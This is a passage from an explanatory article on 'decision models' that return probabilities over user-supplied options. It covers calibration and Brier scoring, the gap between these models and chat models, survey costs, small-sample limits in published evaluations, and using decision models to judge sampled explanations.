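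If Hume is right about the final step, Jev's probabilities are not token probabilities. Different wordings of an answer would not split its probability. There would also be no coverage to measure, because the probabilities would always sum to one over the user's options, even when none of them fits. A user can reduce this problem by adding an option such as "Something else".

Separate branches would also prevent one survey question from influencing the answer to another in the same request. An experimenter can test this by sending a question alone and then with others, and comparing the probabilities.

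### What the probabilities mean

Training probabilities against outcomes, for example with the Brier score as the penalty, teaches a model to estimate which option is right. Suppose option A is right in 80% of similar cases. A model that always gives A 100% has an average penalty of 0.20, and one that always gives it 50% has a penalty of 0.25. The penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when the model gives A 80%.

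A well-calibrated decision model would therefore return 80/20, while a chat model trained only for right answers would output A every time, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. Both distributions can be correct, because the first estimates how likely each answer is to be true and the second describes how often the chat model outputs each answer.

OpenAI's chat model and decision model are easy to confuse because both are called GPT-6 Luna. The Decisions API is fast, so it probably doesn't write a long chain of thought first, and its probabilities may also differ from the chat model's answers after reasoning. An experimenter can compare them by asking the chat model the same questions many times and counting its answers.

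Opinion questions raise a further problem because they have no outcome to train against. Willison asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it rated Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. The ratings come without explanation, so users can't tell what they are based on. Willison warns that such numbers can hide bias, and hopes nobody will use them to rank job applicants.

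Running surveys this way costs little. Willison listed prices of 4.2 cents per million input tokens for Jev and 10 cents for OpenAI's service, with no charge for output. With 50 tokens per question and 200 to describe each group, Jian and colleagues' whole survey would take about 20 million tokens and cost $0.83 with Jev or $2 with OpenAI. The results might estimate how those groups would answer, which researchers could test against the real survey, but they would not show how a chat model answers when asked to play a member of each group.

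### Independent tests

Outside tests of decision models have started to appear, but good accuracy doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. In October 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, with Hamel Husain) compared six of these models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work. People had already marked each record as a pass or a failure, and each model returned a probability of failure.

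By default, the services classify a record as a failure if its predicted probability of failure is at least 0.50. Saha and Husain describe a model that gives every failure a probability of 0.40 and every passing record 0.10. The model ranks the records perfectly, but the default threshold catches no failures, while a threshold of 0.30 catches them all. The model is also badly calibrated, because every record it gives a 40% chance of failure is a failure.

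They therefore looked for a better threshold for each model, at which at least 80% of the flagged records would be real failures and the model would catch at least 80% of all failures. OpenAI's service, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra could meet both requirements, and OpenAI's separated failures from passes best. These results can help users choose a model for that task, but changing the threshold doesn't calibrate a model, because the probabilities stay the same.

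A set of 100 records is also small for measuring calibration. Five equal bins would hold 20 records each, so a failure rate near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the test would miss moderate overconfidence. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes 400 records per bin.

Companies' own results can be even harder to interpret. Box, which sells software for storing business documents, reported in OpenAI's announcement that the Decisions API chose where to send documents about five times faster than the ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. The test had 30 cases, and a system that makes no mistakes in 30 cases could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

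A decision model may not pick the right option much more often than an open model using the first-token method. On 102 public test cases from TypeSafe, NOT JEV reports 84.5% agreement with the expected answers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with the 88.3% that TypeSafe published for Jev. The gap is about four cases, and each percentage has a standard error of more than 3 points. These figures measure only whether the top option was right, so Jev's probabilities could still be much better.

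### Using decision models with long answers

Decision models don't give a distribution over explanations, because the user has to supply the options. The programmer Kyle Pena tried to get around this with jevchat, which repeatedly queries Jev for the next symbol in a reply. Willison calls the result a terrible chat model. A reply of 500 symbols takes 500 decisions, and multiplying their probabilities would give a sequence probability with all the problems described earlier.

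A more practical use is to sample explanations from a chat model and have a decision model judge which option each one supports. If each explanation is 200 tokens and the question is 50, reading 100 explanations would cost a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's price. Writing them with GPT-6 Sol would cost about 20 cents, or more if the model reasons first. The experimenter still has to check a sample of the decisions by hand for reading errors.
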